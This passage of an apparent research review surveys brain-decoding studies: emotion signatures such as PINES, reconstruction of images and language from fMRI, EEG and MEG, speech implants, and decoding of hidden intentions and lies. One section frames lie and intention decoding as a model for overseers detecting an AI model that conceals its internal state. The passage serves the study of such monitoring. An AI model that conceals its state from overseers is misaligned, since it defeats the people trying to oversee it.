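If a decoder works across people, researchers can publish its weights as a map, with one weight per voxel, and anyone can apply it to a new scan without further training. Such a map is often called a signature. Most signatures cover the whole brain, partly because the search for one region per emotion had failed. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* reports that meta-analyses found no region that a single emotion activates both consistently and exclusively.

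In *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015) built the Picture-Induced Negative Emotion Signature, or PINES. They scanned 121 people who looked at unpleasant and neutral pictures and rated from 1 to 5 how negative they felt after each one. Using these ratings accounts for people who react differently to the same picture, such as someone who loves spiders. The researchers combined each person's scans at each rating level, then fitted a brain map whose weights best predicted the level. They tested the map on a separate group of 61 people. Among the 47 who had used both ends of the scale, it distinguished level 5 from level 1 with 93.5 percent accuracy, using one threshold for everybody. In an easier forced-choice test, which compared two scans from the same person, it identified the more negative one every time.

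Averaging explains some of the gap between this result and Kim's 61 percent. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for averaging over time, a decoder that is right on 61 percent of single trials would need to average about 29 independent trials to reach 93.5 percent. Chang's test volunteers rated only about thirty pictures across five levels, and averaging six trials per level would raise accuracy to about 75 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the larger training sample, comparing only the two ends of the scale, and using neutral pictures as the contrast.

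To check whether PINES simply detects arousal, Chang and colleagues applied it to scans of 28 people who felt painful heat. PINES could not reliably distinguish strong pain from mild pain (its 61 percent accuracy was not significantly above chance), while an existing signature for pain did so with 82 percent accuracy. PINES also separated scans of strong negative emotion from scans of strong pain 93 percent of the time. Because pain is both intense and unpleasant, these results are good evidence that PINES measures neither arousal nor unpleasantness in general, which makes it narrower than "valence" suggests. A direct test for arousal would add exciting, pleasant pictures, but Chang and colleagues leave positive emotion to future work.

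The signature did not depend on the visual areas at the back of the brain or on the regions best known for emotion. Retrained without the occipital lobe, it still distinguished level 5 from level 1 in every forced-choice comparison. The average activity of the amygdala distinguished the two levels with only 55 percent accuracy, no better than chance, and deleting any one of nine clusters of regions from the map left the signature's accuracy at 85 percent or higher. The decoders that transfer well draw on the whole brain, most of it cortex, whereas Byrnes's theory gave a reason to expect the best transfer from deep, innate structures. Scanners resolve those structures so poorly that this is hardly evidence against the theory, but the transfer does not support it either.

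Other laboratories have since applied PINES to new volunteers. In *Brain mediators of negative affect-induced physical symptom reporting*, its response was stronger for unpleasant than for neutral material in thirty patients with functional somatic syndromes (lasting bodily symptoms that no known disease explains) and in thirty healthy people. The average difference was 1.14 standard deviations in the patients and 0.97 in the healthy people. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 87 percent of patients and 83 percent of healthy people responded more strongly to the unpleasant material on this measure. These percentages are somewhat lower than Chang's, as expected when the comparison includes mildly unpleasant material as well as the most unpleasant.

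### Categories or dimensions

PINES does not distinguish one negative emotion from another. Its response to each picture correlated at 0.88 or more with other people's ratings of the picture for sadness, anger, disgust and fear. Kragel and LaBar (2015), in *Multivariate neural biomarkers of emotional states are categorically distinct*, derived separate patterns for contentment, amusement, surprise, fear, anger, sadness and a neutral state from scans of people who watched films and listened to instrumental music. Kragel, Knodt and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain*, report that these patterns tracked the experience of particular emotions independently of valence and arousal, accounting for 57 percent of the variation on average. They then applied the patterns to people at rest, where the decoding could not rely on the sights and sounds of a film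 or piece of music.

*Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* criticises this style of research, in which experimenters begin with a list of emotions, choose films that evoke the clearest cases of each, and train a classifier to separate them. The classifier may succeed even if there is no natural boundary between fear and anger in the brain, because the experimenters have already left out the cases in between. Researchers can guard against this by sampling emotional material very widely, and by grouping the scans without labels to see whether the groups match the emotions.

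In *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed* (2020), Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues scanned five people's brains as they watched 2,181 short silent videos. Other people had already rated each video on 34 emotion categories, such as joy, horror and awkwardness, and on 14 broad dimensions, including valence and arousal. The researchers trained linear decoders on each viewer's scans to predict all 48 ratings. They could predict most of the categories, but not envy, contempt or guilt, which few of the videos evoked.

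They then used the predicted ratings to decide which of two videos a person had been watching. The category ratings identified the right video 81.9 percent of the time and the dimension ratings 68.7 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Part of this advantage came from having 34 numbers instead of 14, but a random selection of 14 categories still scored 75.4 percent. When they predicted brain activity from the ratings instead, the categories worked better in 368 of 370 brain regions and the dimensions in none. Adding the dimensions to a model that already had the categories increased the number of voxels it could predict by only 1.8 percent, while adding the categories to a model that had the dimensions increased it by 75.9 percent.

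Horikawa and colleagues also sorted the brain responses into 27 clusters without using ratings. The videos that scored highest for disgust or sexual desire mostly fell into a few clusters, while the most pleasant and most unpleasant videos were scattered over many. This partly answers the objection that the labels create the categories.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that the brain stores emotion mainly as a couple of broad quantities. They do not show that valence is harder to decode than category. Detailed information helps to identify a video, and even a perfect valence decoder could not tell apart two equally unpleasant videos. Valence also more or less follows from category, so a guess about valence should still be at least as accurate as a guess about category. But the experiment undermines one explanation of that accuracy, which is that valence has its own especially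 clear signal. Decoders may instead compute valence as a summary of richer information.

The experiment had only five viewers. The emotion ratings came from other people, so the decoders may have picked up what the viewers thought a scene would make someone feel rather than what they felt. Subject matter is less of a concern than in most studies because, in several frontal, parietal and temporal regions, the emotion ratings predicted brain activity better than descriptions of each video's objects or themes did.

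Decoding finer emotion categories has been less successful when the decoder has less to work with or must generalize further. In *Universal and culture-tuned neural codes for vocal emotion*, a study with Japanese and Canadian voices, a decoder chose among five vocal expressions using activity in an area of the left temporal lobe that processes sound. It averaged 22 percent correct, where guessing gives 20, and ranged from 31 percent for sad voices to 17 percent for angry ones. *Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions* found no emotion code common to faces, voices and bodies. Earlier experiments had found one, but their participants had to name the emotion they perceived, so the brain activity shared across faces and voices may have come from the labelling.

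### New scanners, cultures and stimuli

The most thorough recent test of transfer comes from research on how people manage emotions. In *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2026) showed 59 people unpleasant and neutral film clips. A cue before each clip told them to react naturally, to accept the feeling without trying to control it, or to reinterpret the scene so that it upset them less (reappraisal). The researchers trained one decoder to distinguish unpleasant clips from neutral ones, and two more to distinguish acceptance and reappraisal, respectively, from a natural reaction to unpleasant clips. They then applied the decoders, without refitting them, to four groups of other people, some of them from different cultures and scanned on different machines.

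The table gives accuracy, with the effect size in parentheses. Chance is 50 percent.

| Test | Negative emotion | Acceptance | Reappraisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 59 people, each left out of training in turn | 94% (3.01) | 78% (1.37) | 83% (1.71) |
| 33 new people, film clips | 100% (3.55) | 70% (0.47) | 88% (1.42) |
| 358 people, still pictures | 94% (2.26) | 69% (0.45) | 81% (1.21) |
| 45 people, still pictures | 82% (0.99) | 44% (0.04) | 76% (0.81) |
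| 33 people, painful heat | 52% (−0.16) | 61% (0.26) | 76% (0.94) |

These tests avoid the main weakness of the earlier cross-person experiments, because both the people and the material in the picture groups were new. The negative-emotion decoder passed them, but the accuracies understate how much its performance declined, because the first row uses a fixed threshold for everyone and the others use the easier forced-choice test. Its effect size fell by two-thirds between the original group and the 45 people who saw pictures. Because the decoder learned to separate unpleasant clips from neutral ones, some of its success could also come from arousal, or from the injuries and threats that unpleasant films and pictures both contain.

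A decoder specific to acceptance should fail on the 45 people who saw pictures and the 33 who felt heat, because they were practising reappraisal. The acceptance decoder's weak result on the 33 new people is more informative, because they were doing what it had learned to detect. In the heat experiment, participants felt pain in both conditions and tried to reinterpret it in one. The negative-emotion decoder did not distinguish the two conditions, which is consistent with PINES's insensitivity to pain. The reappraisal decoder distinguished them only after the researchers removed the brain's visual network from the analysis. With the whole brain included, it performed poorly.

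Jiang and colleagues also tested PINES, a signature built in the United States from still pictures, on their 33 new volunteers. PINES detected when the volunteers were watching unpleasant film clips, although the decoder trained on film did better.

In a further test, the reappraisal decoder scored 69 percent in men who did not use cannabis and 59 percent, which was not reliably above chance, in men who used it heavily. The negative-emotion decoder scored 94 percent in both groups. The reappraisal decoder may have scored lower in the users because it did not suit that population or because the state itself was weaker in them. The scans alone could not show which, but the users also reported less success at reducing their negative feelings, which favours the second explanation.

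### How far people share the signal

A decoder trained on other people's scans sometimes outperforms one trained on a person's own. When Chang and colleagues predicted ratings of individual pictures, the group map PINES reached a correlation of 0.66, while maps trained on each participant alone averaged 0.54. In 2017, Bush and colleagues could not decode valence from whole-brain activity within individuals, but their whole-brain decoder worked across people. Kim and colleagues found that decoding worked better within individuals than across them. The amount of data probably explains these results. Bush's participants supplied 45 trials each and Kim's 128, while PINES drew on 121 people. Averaging over a large group can reduce noise that would obscure the signal in one person's data, even if the group map fits no individual brain very closely. In Chang's study, the individual maps correlated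 only 0.11 with PINES on average, and much of the mismatch must come from noise in the individual maps.

With over two thousand trials per person, Horikawa and colleagues could compare individuals more directly. For each emotion, they mapped how well each brain region predicted it. They then tried to match one person's map, such as the one for fear, to the correct map among five from another person. They succeeded 71 percent of the time for categories and 59 percent for dimensions, where chance was 20 percent. People therefore seem to share the layout of the finer emotions at least as much as that of valence and arousal. If people shared only a simple innate valence signal, matching should have been more accurate for dimensions than for categories.

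Some of what transfers between participants may be people's shared judgments of the pictures. In the 2018 experiment by Bush and colleagues, predictions that pooled models from different participants correlated at 0.61 with the pictures' normative valence and at 0.47 with their normative arousal. The cross-person correlation with each participant's own skin conductance response, which rises with bodily arousal, was 0.09. Skin conductance is a noisy measure, so the true relation is probably stronger. Still, the decoders predicted what most people think of a picture far better than how strongly a particular participant reacted to it.

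For a single clip or picture, the valence signal shared across people allows roughly 60 percent accuracy on a two-way choice, or a few hundredths of a bit. Strong negative emotion is much easier to distinguish from a neutral state. When responses are averaged over several trials, it can be detected in more than four out of five people, including people in other countries viewing different material, as long as the distress comes from something they see rather than from pain.

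## Decoding objects, images, words and sentences from the brain

Decoders of specific content grew out of decoders of broad categories. In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues scanned six volunteers as they looked at pictures from eight categories, including faces, houses, cats and shoes. They split each person's scans into two halves and matched the activity pattern for each category in one half with the patterns in the other. The matches were almost always right, even when they left out the voxels that responded most strongly to a category. The pattern across many voxels therefore carried information about the category, and most brain decoders since have relied on such patterns.

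A decoder of this kind can only output categories from its training set. The 2017 paper *Generic decoding of seen and imagined objects using hierarchical visual features* avoided this limit by decoding visual features instead. The researchers scanned people looking at photographs from 150 categories and trained a decoder to predict the numbers that an image-recognition network computes for each photograph. They then compared the numbers predicted from a new scan with the average numbers for each of 15,372 categories and chose the closest category. The decoder could identify objects from categories that weren't in its training set and, to some extent, objects that people only imagined.

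Most recent content decoders translate brain activity into an embedding, the list of numbers an AI model uses to represent a picture, word or sentence, and then look for the nearest known item. To reconstruct a picture, they pass the embedding to a generative model, which draws a new picture. Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Diffusion*, report that their reconstructions were closer to the true picture than to a different one in 96.4 percent of comparisons when an AI model judged the likeness by content, but the pixel-by-pixel correlation with the true picture was only 0.24. If someone looks at a bear in a field, such a system may well draw a bear in a field, but in a different pose and facing another way.

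### Continuous language from fMRI

People speak more than two words a second, while the blood response to each word lasts about ten seconds, so a single fMRI image mixes the effects of twenty or more words. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Tang, LeBel and colleagues dealt with this by generating guesses at the words and testing them. Three volunteers each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner. For each volunteer, the researchers trained an encoding model, which predicts how each voxel will respond to a stretch of text, the reverse of what a decoder does.

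The program decodes a new recording by having a language model generate words that could plausibly continue the text so far. The encoding model predicts the brain activity that each extended text would produce. The program compares these predictions with the actual scans, keeps the several texts that match best and repeats the process. Suppose the text so far is "she opened the" and the language model generates "door", "window" and "letter". If the scans look most like the predicted response to "she opened the letter", that version ranks first. Because the program keeps several versions, one that ranked second or third can still move into first place if it matches later scans better.

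The output rarely contains the exact words. Its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number spoken, was between 0.92 and 0.94. The meaning is often closer to the original. In one passage, a narrator did not know whether to scream, cry or run away, and instead told someone, "leave me alone." In the decoded version, the narrator "started to scream and cry", and another woman wanted to be left alone. The decoder recovered the distress and the demand, but it attributed the demand to the wrong person and added screaming that never happened.

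Current language decoders may recover less than the gist of speech. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that they capture grammatical features better than meaning, and that sentences rich in meaning are harder to decode.

The method also required cooperation. When Tang and colleagues trained a decoder on other people's scans, it scored barely above chance, so each volunteer had to supply many hours of data. Volunteers could still defeat a decoder trained on their own scans by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

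### Single words from EEG and MEG

EEG and MEG are fast enough to separate one word from the next. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) assembled nine datasets in which 723 people read or heard a total of five million words in Dutch, English or French. For each dataset, they trained a network to predict each word's embedding from a three-second window of signal, using the signals for the rest of the sentence as context. On the best dataset, the network's top ten guesses out of 250 words included the right one 37 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent by chance. A linear decoder reached about 6 percent.

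Scores were higher for MEG than for EEG, but the two used different texts, so the device may not explain the whole difference. Scores were also higher for reading than for listening, even with identical sentences, probably because the brain's visual response to a written word reveals its length. Across datasets, accuracy rose weakly with the hours recorded from each person but not consistently with total hours. The fMRI study on limited participants also supports collecting more data from each person over recruiting more people, though it had only eight volunteers.

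Noise appears to be the main obstacle. In a dataset of three people who listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, averaging the predictions for eight occurrences of a word raised the top-ten score from under 40 percent to nearly 80 percent. Wrong guesses still matched the true word's length and part of speech more often than chance would predict. For example, "Sherlock Holmes sat up with a whistle" became "Sherlock Holmes stretched up on the wall".

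These scores come from a favourable set-up. The decoder needs to know when each word began, and participants only listened or read, whereas a paralysed person would want to produce their own words.

### Electrodes where speech is prepared

Implanted speech decoders mostly use electrodes on or in the motor cortex, which sends commands to the lips, tongue and larynx. Different sounds require different movements, so activity in this region is better for decoding exact words than their meaning. In *Direct speech reconstruction from sensorimotor brain activity with optimized deep learning models*, Berezutskaya, Freudenburg and colleagues (2023) recorded from electrode grids on the brain's surface as five people said twelve words aloud, ten times each. The researchers reconstructed the sound of each word from the brain activity, and a classifier identified the word from that sound with 92 to 100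 percent accuracy, where chance is 8 percent.

Decoding is harder with larger vocabularies and in people who cannot speak. With a 50-word vocabulary, d'Ascoli and colleagues report that their decoder's first guess was right 20 percent of the time, compared with 39.5 percent for an earlier decoder that used an implant in the motor cortex. By the usual formula, these scores correspond to 0.43 and 1.28 bits per word, so the implant supplied about three times as much information, though its user was producing words rather than perceiving them.

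The motor cortex is also active when people talk to themselves silently. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied people who had microelectrodes implanted in the motor cortex because paralysis had impaired their speech. Attempted, imagined and heard speech produced similar patterns of activity. When participants imagined saying a sentence, a decoder with a 125,000-word vocabulary got up to 74 percent of the words right. It could also detect some of the numbers participants used when they silently counted shapes on a screen and were not trying to communicate.

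However, the patterns for attempted and inner speech differed along one direction in the neural activity, which the researchers call motor intent. Motor intent is whether someone means to speak, a coarse state that is separate from the content of the words. This difference allowed Kunz and colleagues to train a decoder of attempted speech to ignore inner speech. For users who prefer to communicate by inner speech, they added a lock that opens only when the user imagines a particular phrase. The system recognised the phrase more than 98 percent of the time.

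### Coarse and fine labels from the same recordings

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-CLIPLM*, come close to the cleaner comparison described earlier, which takes coarse and fine labels from the same recordings. They used EEG recordings of people reading sentences, and trained decoders to identify keywords from lists of 50, 100, 200 or 500 words. They counted how often the right word was among a decoder's five best guesses, which is obviously easier with a short list. To correct for this, one can adapt the earlier formula for bits to a set of five guesses. With N words and a top-five accuracy of P, the information gained is:

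B = log₂ N − H(P) − P log₂ 5 − (1 − P) log₂(N − 5)

Here H(P) is the uncertainty about whether the right word is among the five guesses, and the last two terms are the uncertainty about which word it is when it is among them and when it is not. For 50 words, this gives 5.644 − 0.976 − 0.950 − 3.246 = 0.472 bits. The formula makes the same assumptions as the earlier one and ignores the order of the five guesses.

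| Words in the list | Top-five accuracy | Chance | Information gained | Share of the information available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40.9% | 10% | 0.47 bits | 8% |
| 100 | 67.6% | 5% | 2.04 bits | 31% |
| 200 | 31.8% | 2.5% | 0.82 bits | 11% |
| 500 | 19.4% | 1% | 0.59 bits | 7% |

The score for 100 words looks wrong. It is far out of line with the others and identical to the paper's main score for identifying whole sentences, so one figure may have been copied in place of the other. In the remaining rows, accuracy falls by half as the list grows from 50 to 500 words, but the information gained does not fall. The short list's higher accuracy comes from having fewer wrong options. (By the same formula, the best score in d'Ascoli and colleagues' MEG work corresponds to 0.80 bits.) However, the words in the short list are no broader than those in the long one, so this experiment tests the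 effect of the number of options, not of coarseness.

Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, kept the number of options constant. They scanned 16 people thinking about the meanings of 180 words, chosen to span English vocabulary. For each person, they trained a linear decoder to turn a scan into a 300-number word embedding. Some of the volunteers then read sentences in the scanner, and the decoder produced an embedding for each sentence without further training. The researchers took two sentences at a time and checked whether the decoded embeddings matched the right sentences better than the swapped ones, so chance is 50 percent in every row of this table.

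| The two sentences concern | Eight readers | Six readers, other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Different topics (an accordion and a butterfly) | 81% | 85% |
| Different things within a topic (an accordion and a clarinet) | 70% | 75% |
| The same thing (two facts about the accordion) | 68% | 70% |

This is the cleanest evidence that coarse distinctions are easier. Every row uses the same scans and decoder, and the decoder never trained on topic labels, so the coarse distinction did not benefit from more training examples per category. The advantage is moderate. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for averaging, telling apart two sentences about the accordion as reliably as a sentence about an accordion from one about a butterfly would take about three and a half to four times as much data per sentence.

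Sentences on different topics have embeddings that are further apart than those of sentences on the same topic, so noise of a given size is less likely to push the decoded embedding closer to the wrong sentence's embedding. The result therefore does not require a special brain signal for topic. If motivational states work the same way, a state will be easy to decode when it changes the network's activity a lot, not merely because it has only two possible values.

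Objects in pictures show a similar pattern. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, reconstructed photographs from fMRI scans and ran object detectors on the results. With a decoder called MindEye2, the reconstruction contained the exact kind of object, such as a zebra, 44 percent of the time, and something from the same broad group, such as any animal, 66 percent of the time. Every exact match also counts as a broad match, so the broad score had to be at least as high. The more informative result is that when the broad group was right, the exact kind was also right about two times in three. The groups contain almost seven kinds on average, so the scans must usually have held a good deal of specific information too, although common objects are easier to guess.

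In other experiments, the finer label is easier to decode. Choo, Nasar and colleagues (2017), in *Neural codes of seeing architectural styles*, showed 22 students photographs from four sets, each with four categories, so chance was always 25 percent. At the best location in the brain, decoders reached 43 percent for types of scene, such as mountains or highways, 34 percent for a building's architectural style and 33 percent for its architect. Finer distinctions were harder across these three sets, but decoders reached 41 percent for which of four unfamiliar men was in a photograph, and an individual man is about as specific as a label can be.

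The decoders could identify the men from activity in early visual cortex, but not from activity in the area specialised for faces. They had probably detected simple visual features that one man's photographs shared, rather than the brain's recognition of him. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* reports that, in two participants, activity in early visual cortex could be used to tell apart individual pictures of objects with about 80 percent accuracy.

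A broad category can be much harder to decode when people read an object's name than when they see its picture. *The neural representation of abstract words may arise through grounding word meaning* cites an EEG experiment by Simanova and colleagues in which decoders identified the category of pictured objects with 77 percent accuracy and succeeded for every participant. When the same people read the objects' names, the decoders succeeded for only two participants, with a best score of 68 percent. Coarseness therefore matters less than whether the recorded region responds strongly to the differences between the options.

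In these experiments, the coarse state closest to a motivation is the task a person is doing. Magnabosco and Hauk (2024), in *Decoding Semantics from Dynamic Brain Activation Patterns*, recorded EEG and MEG while people saw the same words in four tasks. In one task, people decided whether a string of letters was a word, and in the other three they made different judgments about meaning. Decoders could identify the task starting 50 to 100 milliseconds after a word appeared, in all six brain regions tested. They could identify the word's category, such as whether it named an animal, only between 250 and 500 milliseconds, and only in four of the regions.

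Fifty milliseconds is too short to read a word, so the early signal must reflect a state that was already in place. This fits the earlier argument that persistent states are easier to decode. However, if volunteers did each task in one long block, slow drift in the equipment or in their alertness would also help a decoder tell the tasks apart.

A person's task also affects which details can be decoded. In *The Anticipatory and Task-Driven Nature of Visual Perception*, decoders distinguished pictures of dogs from pictures of frogs with up to 82 percent accuracy when the preceding question was about the particular kind of animal. After a broader question, such as whether the animal was a mammal, the best accuracy for the same pictures was 70 percent. The EEG experiment in *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required* found a larger effect.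 Decoders could separate birds from other animals from 140 milliseconds onwards when volunteers had to tell them apart, but hardly at all when answering "animal" was enough.

### What the generative model supplies

Much of the detail in a sentence or picture decoded from the brain can come from the generative model. Yang and colleagues gave keywords decoded from EEG to a language model, which wrote a sentence around them. They then checked whether the true sentence was among the five in the dataset that most resembled the result. The true sentence was among them 38 percent of the time when the model had only the keywords, and 68 percent when it also had instructions for reasoning and five similar sentences from the dataset. The EEG recordings were the same in both conditions, so the extra 30 percentage points came from the added instructions and sentences. The sentences given to the model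 came from the full list, so they could include the correct answer.

To measure how much the EEG signal contributed, the researchers replaced the decoded keywords with random ones. The score dropped from 91 percent to 12 percent, so the signal mattered a great deal. But random keywords should have scored no better than blind guessing, which is below 2 percent for lists of 300 to 400 sentences. The difference suggests that the test leaked some information about the answers.

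In *The Semantic Bottleneck*, Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) test whether aiming for gist recovers more information from brain signals. They used over 62 hours of MEG from one person listening to Sherlock Holmes stories. Their decoder converts the signal for a whole sentence into a single embedding of the sentence's meaning, from which another model writes text. The text scored 0.830 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to rate similarity of meaning, but the system still scored 0.819 when given noise instead of brain signals.

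They compared this with d'Ascoli and colleagues' word decoder, which scored 0.820 with brain signals and 0.794 with noise. The decoder of meaning scored higher, but brain signals improved the word decoder's score by more than twice as much. On a measure of matching words, brain signals added 0.118 for the word decoder and only 0.014 for the decoder of meaning. Although the word decoder had the advantage of being given each word's start time, these results don't support the idea that the gist of a sentence is easier to read from MEG than its words. They also show why a high score for similarity of meaning needs a noise control.

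### New concepts and new people

A generative model can also hide a decoder's failure on content missing from its training data. Kim, Park and colleagues removed every image containing a certain group of objects, such as animals, from one person's training data, then tested the decoder on images that contained them. They did this for twelve groups and four people. With the group removed, MindEye2 drew the exact kind of object in 10 percent of cases, down from 44, and something from the right group in 24 percent, down from 66. It kept 22 percent of its original success rate for exact objects and 37 percent for broad groups. The score for broad groups held up proportionally better in all three decoders they tested, though both scores fell heavily.

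The usual measure of reconstruction quality fell only from 93 to 84 percent, so it barely reflected the problem. This measure, also used by Zhang and colleagues, is how often a reconstruction resembles the true picture more than another picture. The generative model still produced scenes that were plausible overall but usually lacked the object in question. Verbalizers for language models can add false detail in a similar way.

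Training MindEye2 on other people's responses to the missing objects did not solve the problem. However, an encoding model trained without the target person's responses to those objects could still predict them fairly well. When a separate MindEye2 decoded the predicted responses, it retained 87 percent of its success with exact objects. Adding predicted responses to the decoder's training data raised its score for exact objects from 10 to 29 percent. They helped even when the encoding model was trained without anyone's scans of the objects, provided it was built on a network already trained to recognise images. The brain's response to a new kind of object is therefore fairly predictable from its responses to others, and much of the decoders' failure comes from how they learn. This makes the failure weaker evidence than it may seem for the prediction from Byrnes's theory that learned concepts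 are laid out differently in each brain.

Content decoders can also work on people whose data they were not trained on, but they lose more accuracy than affect decoders, which lose a few percentage points. In Yang and colleagues' EEG experiment, the decoder ranked the correct keyword in its top five for 32 percent of words when tested on new readers, compared with 5 percent by chance. This amounts to about half a bit of information. d'Ascoli and colleagues' network has a layer fitted to each individual, so it cannot be used on a new person until that layer is retrained.

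*Many Brains, One Geometry* (Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to decode images from the brain. It trained a single decoder on eight fMRI datasets from 77 people to identify which picture or video a person had seen, out of roughly 12,500 candidates. The decoder's ten best guesses included the right one 38 percent of the time on the best dataset and 0.3 percent on the worst, compared with 0.08 percent by chance. Some of this success may come from recognising which experiment a scan belongs to, since that alone rules out most candidates. Wrong guesses often showed the same category of object or type of scene as the right one, as one would expect if broad distinctions are the most resistant to noise.

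To test transfer, they trained versions with no participant-specific settings and left out one whole dataset at a time, including all of its people and pictures. Accuracy on the left-out dataset rose in all seven cases as they added other datasets to the training, by 11 to 92 percent of its starting value. Content decoders therefore learn something that people share, and they learn more of it from more varied data. These gains are relative, so accuracy may still be low even where it nearly doubled.

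Category decoders also transfer between types of stimuli. In *Spatiotemporal Properties of Common Semantic Categories for Words and Pictures*, decoders trained on MEG responses to written words could classify responses to pictures, and vice versa. *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition for Natural Images* reports the same transfer between photographs and line drawings. Transfer between words and pictures is a stricter test than most affect decoders have passed, because a word and a picture of the same thing share almost no visual features.

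Tang and Huth have since reduced how much data the language decoder needs from its user. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2024), they trained it on several reference participants, then used responses to the same stories or films to learn a mapping between those participants' brains and a new person's. The decoded text was related in meaning to what the new person heard, even when the mapping was learned only from silent films. A new user no longer has to listen to 16 hours of stories, but still has to lie in the scanner and pay attention to the film.

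## Decoding hidden intentions and lies from the brain

Most volunteers in the experiments described so far had nothing to hide. To detect deception in an AI model, an overseer needs a decoder that works when the model conceals its state. The closest human cases are private plans and lies, which the experiments in this section treat as coarse states, usually with two possible values.

### Private plans

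Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, asked eight people to decide privately whether to add or subtract two numbers they had not yet seen. After a cue to choose, they held the choice in mind for 2.7 to 10.8 seconds. The numbers then appeared, followed two seconds later by four possible answers: the correct sum, the correct difference and two wrong numbers. Each person's answer revealed their earlier choice. Because the answers appeared in random positions, nobody could plan a finger movement during the delay, so the decoder cannot have relied on one.

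The researchers trained classifiers on fMRI activity from the delay, one small area of the brain at a time. At the best location, in the medial prefrontal cortex (the inner surface of the frontal lobes), accuracy was 71 percent, where chance is 50. This corresponds to 0.13 bits per decision, which is probably a slight overestimate because the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. The two plans produced the same average activity there and differed only in the detailed pattern. Once the volunteers began to calculate, accuracy at this location fell to chance and a region further back became informative. A decoder that reads only the first location would therefore stop detecting an intention as soon as the person acted on it.

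The decoder may also have picked up something other than the plan. People are bad at choosing at random, and their choices often depend on the one before. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, repeated the task without a scanner and gave a classifier only each volunteer's previous choice. It predicted the next choice with 64 percent accuracy. If brain activity from one trial lingered into the next trial's delay, the decoder could have used it to make the same kind of prediction. Volunteers may also have kept the plan in mind by silently repeating "add" or "subtract". In that case the decoder detected a word, which is specific content that happens to reveal the intention.

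### Choices before awareness

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon et al., 2008) tested whether a decoder could detect a choice before the person was aware of making it. Volunteers watched a letter that changed every half second, pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge, and then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They reported making 89 percent of their decisions within a second of the press. Yet seven seconds before the reported decision, activity at the very front of the brain already predicted which button they would press. Because the blood response lags behind neural activity, the lead may have been as long as ten seconds.

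However, accuracy was only 60 percent, or about 0.03 bits of information per choice. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011) repeated the task with a more powerful scanner and reached 57 percent. Scores this low don't show that the brain had already settled the choice. A slight preference for one button in the seconds before deciding could produce the same result.

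The previous button press could explain the decoder's accuracy here too. Soon and colleagues excluded 24 of 36 people for not pressing the two buttons about equally often. When Lages and Jaworska applied the same rule to their own volunteers, the previous press predicted the next one with 62 percent accuracy. With all but one of their volunteers included, accuracy was 55 percent, not reliably above chance. Lages and Jaworska do not think this is enough to dismiss the original finding. The brain decoder's accuracy rose from chance before the decision and fell back afterwards, whereas a trace of the last press should only fade.

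Jeay Bizot (2023) used electrical recordings instead of fMRI. General preparatory activity began a second or more before a spontaneous press, but a classifier could not predict the person's choice until just before the movement. These results suggest that a decoder can detect that a person is about to act before it can detect which action they will take.

### A change of setting

Even a cooperative person's intention can become unreadable when the situation changes. In *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* (Uithol, Görgen et al., 2023), researchers asked 26 people to imagine themselves at breakfast or in a supermarket. A sentence gave them a reason either to open a carton or to put it down, and they held their decision in mind for six seconds. The researchers trained and tested a separate decoder for each person.

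When the setting and the reason stayed the same, accuracy was 54 to 56 percent, depending on the brain region. The decoders still worked when the reason changed, so they were not just recognising a particular sentence. When the setting changed, accuracy dropped to 50 to 52 percent and was not reliably above chance in any region. The statistical evidence that no signal is shared across settings is only weak to moderate, and the scanner may have missed a faint one. But replacing a picture of a breakfast table with one of a shop is a small change compared with the range of situations in which people form intentions.

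Another obstacle is that "it is hard to generalize from person to person," as Haynes, who worked on all four of these fMRI experiments, told Psychiatric News.

### Lies told on instruction

A lie detector has to recognise deceit whatever the lie is about, so it must generalise further than a decoder of two known plans. *fMRI Lie Detection* (Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 23 studies. In most of them, researchers told participants when to lie. In one early experiment, they gave volunteers two playing cards and told them to admit having one and deny having the other. In another, volunteers "stole" either a ring or a watch and then denied taking either, so one denial was a lie and the other was true. The researchers compared brain activity during lies with activity during true answers and attributed the difference to deception.

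On average across groups, lying produced more activity in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex and in the anterior insula, a region folded beneath the surface of the brain. No region responded in all or nearly all of the studies. Group averages also can't show whether a particular person is lying, and only a minority of studies tested that. Those that pooled many answers from each person reported accuracies of 69 to 100 percent. For single answers, two analyses of the same dataset reached 78 and 88 percent. But in that experiment, the button press required for a lie was much more common than the one required for the truth, so the decoder may have detected the rarer movement.

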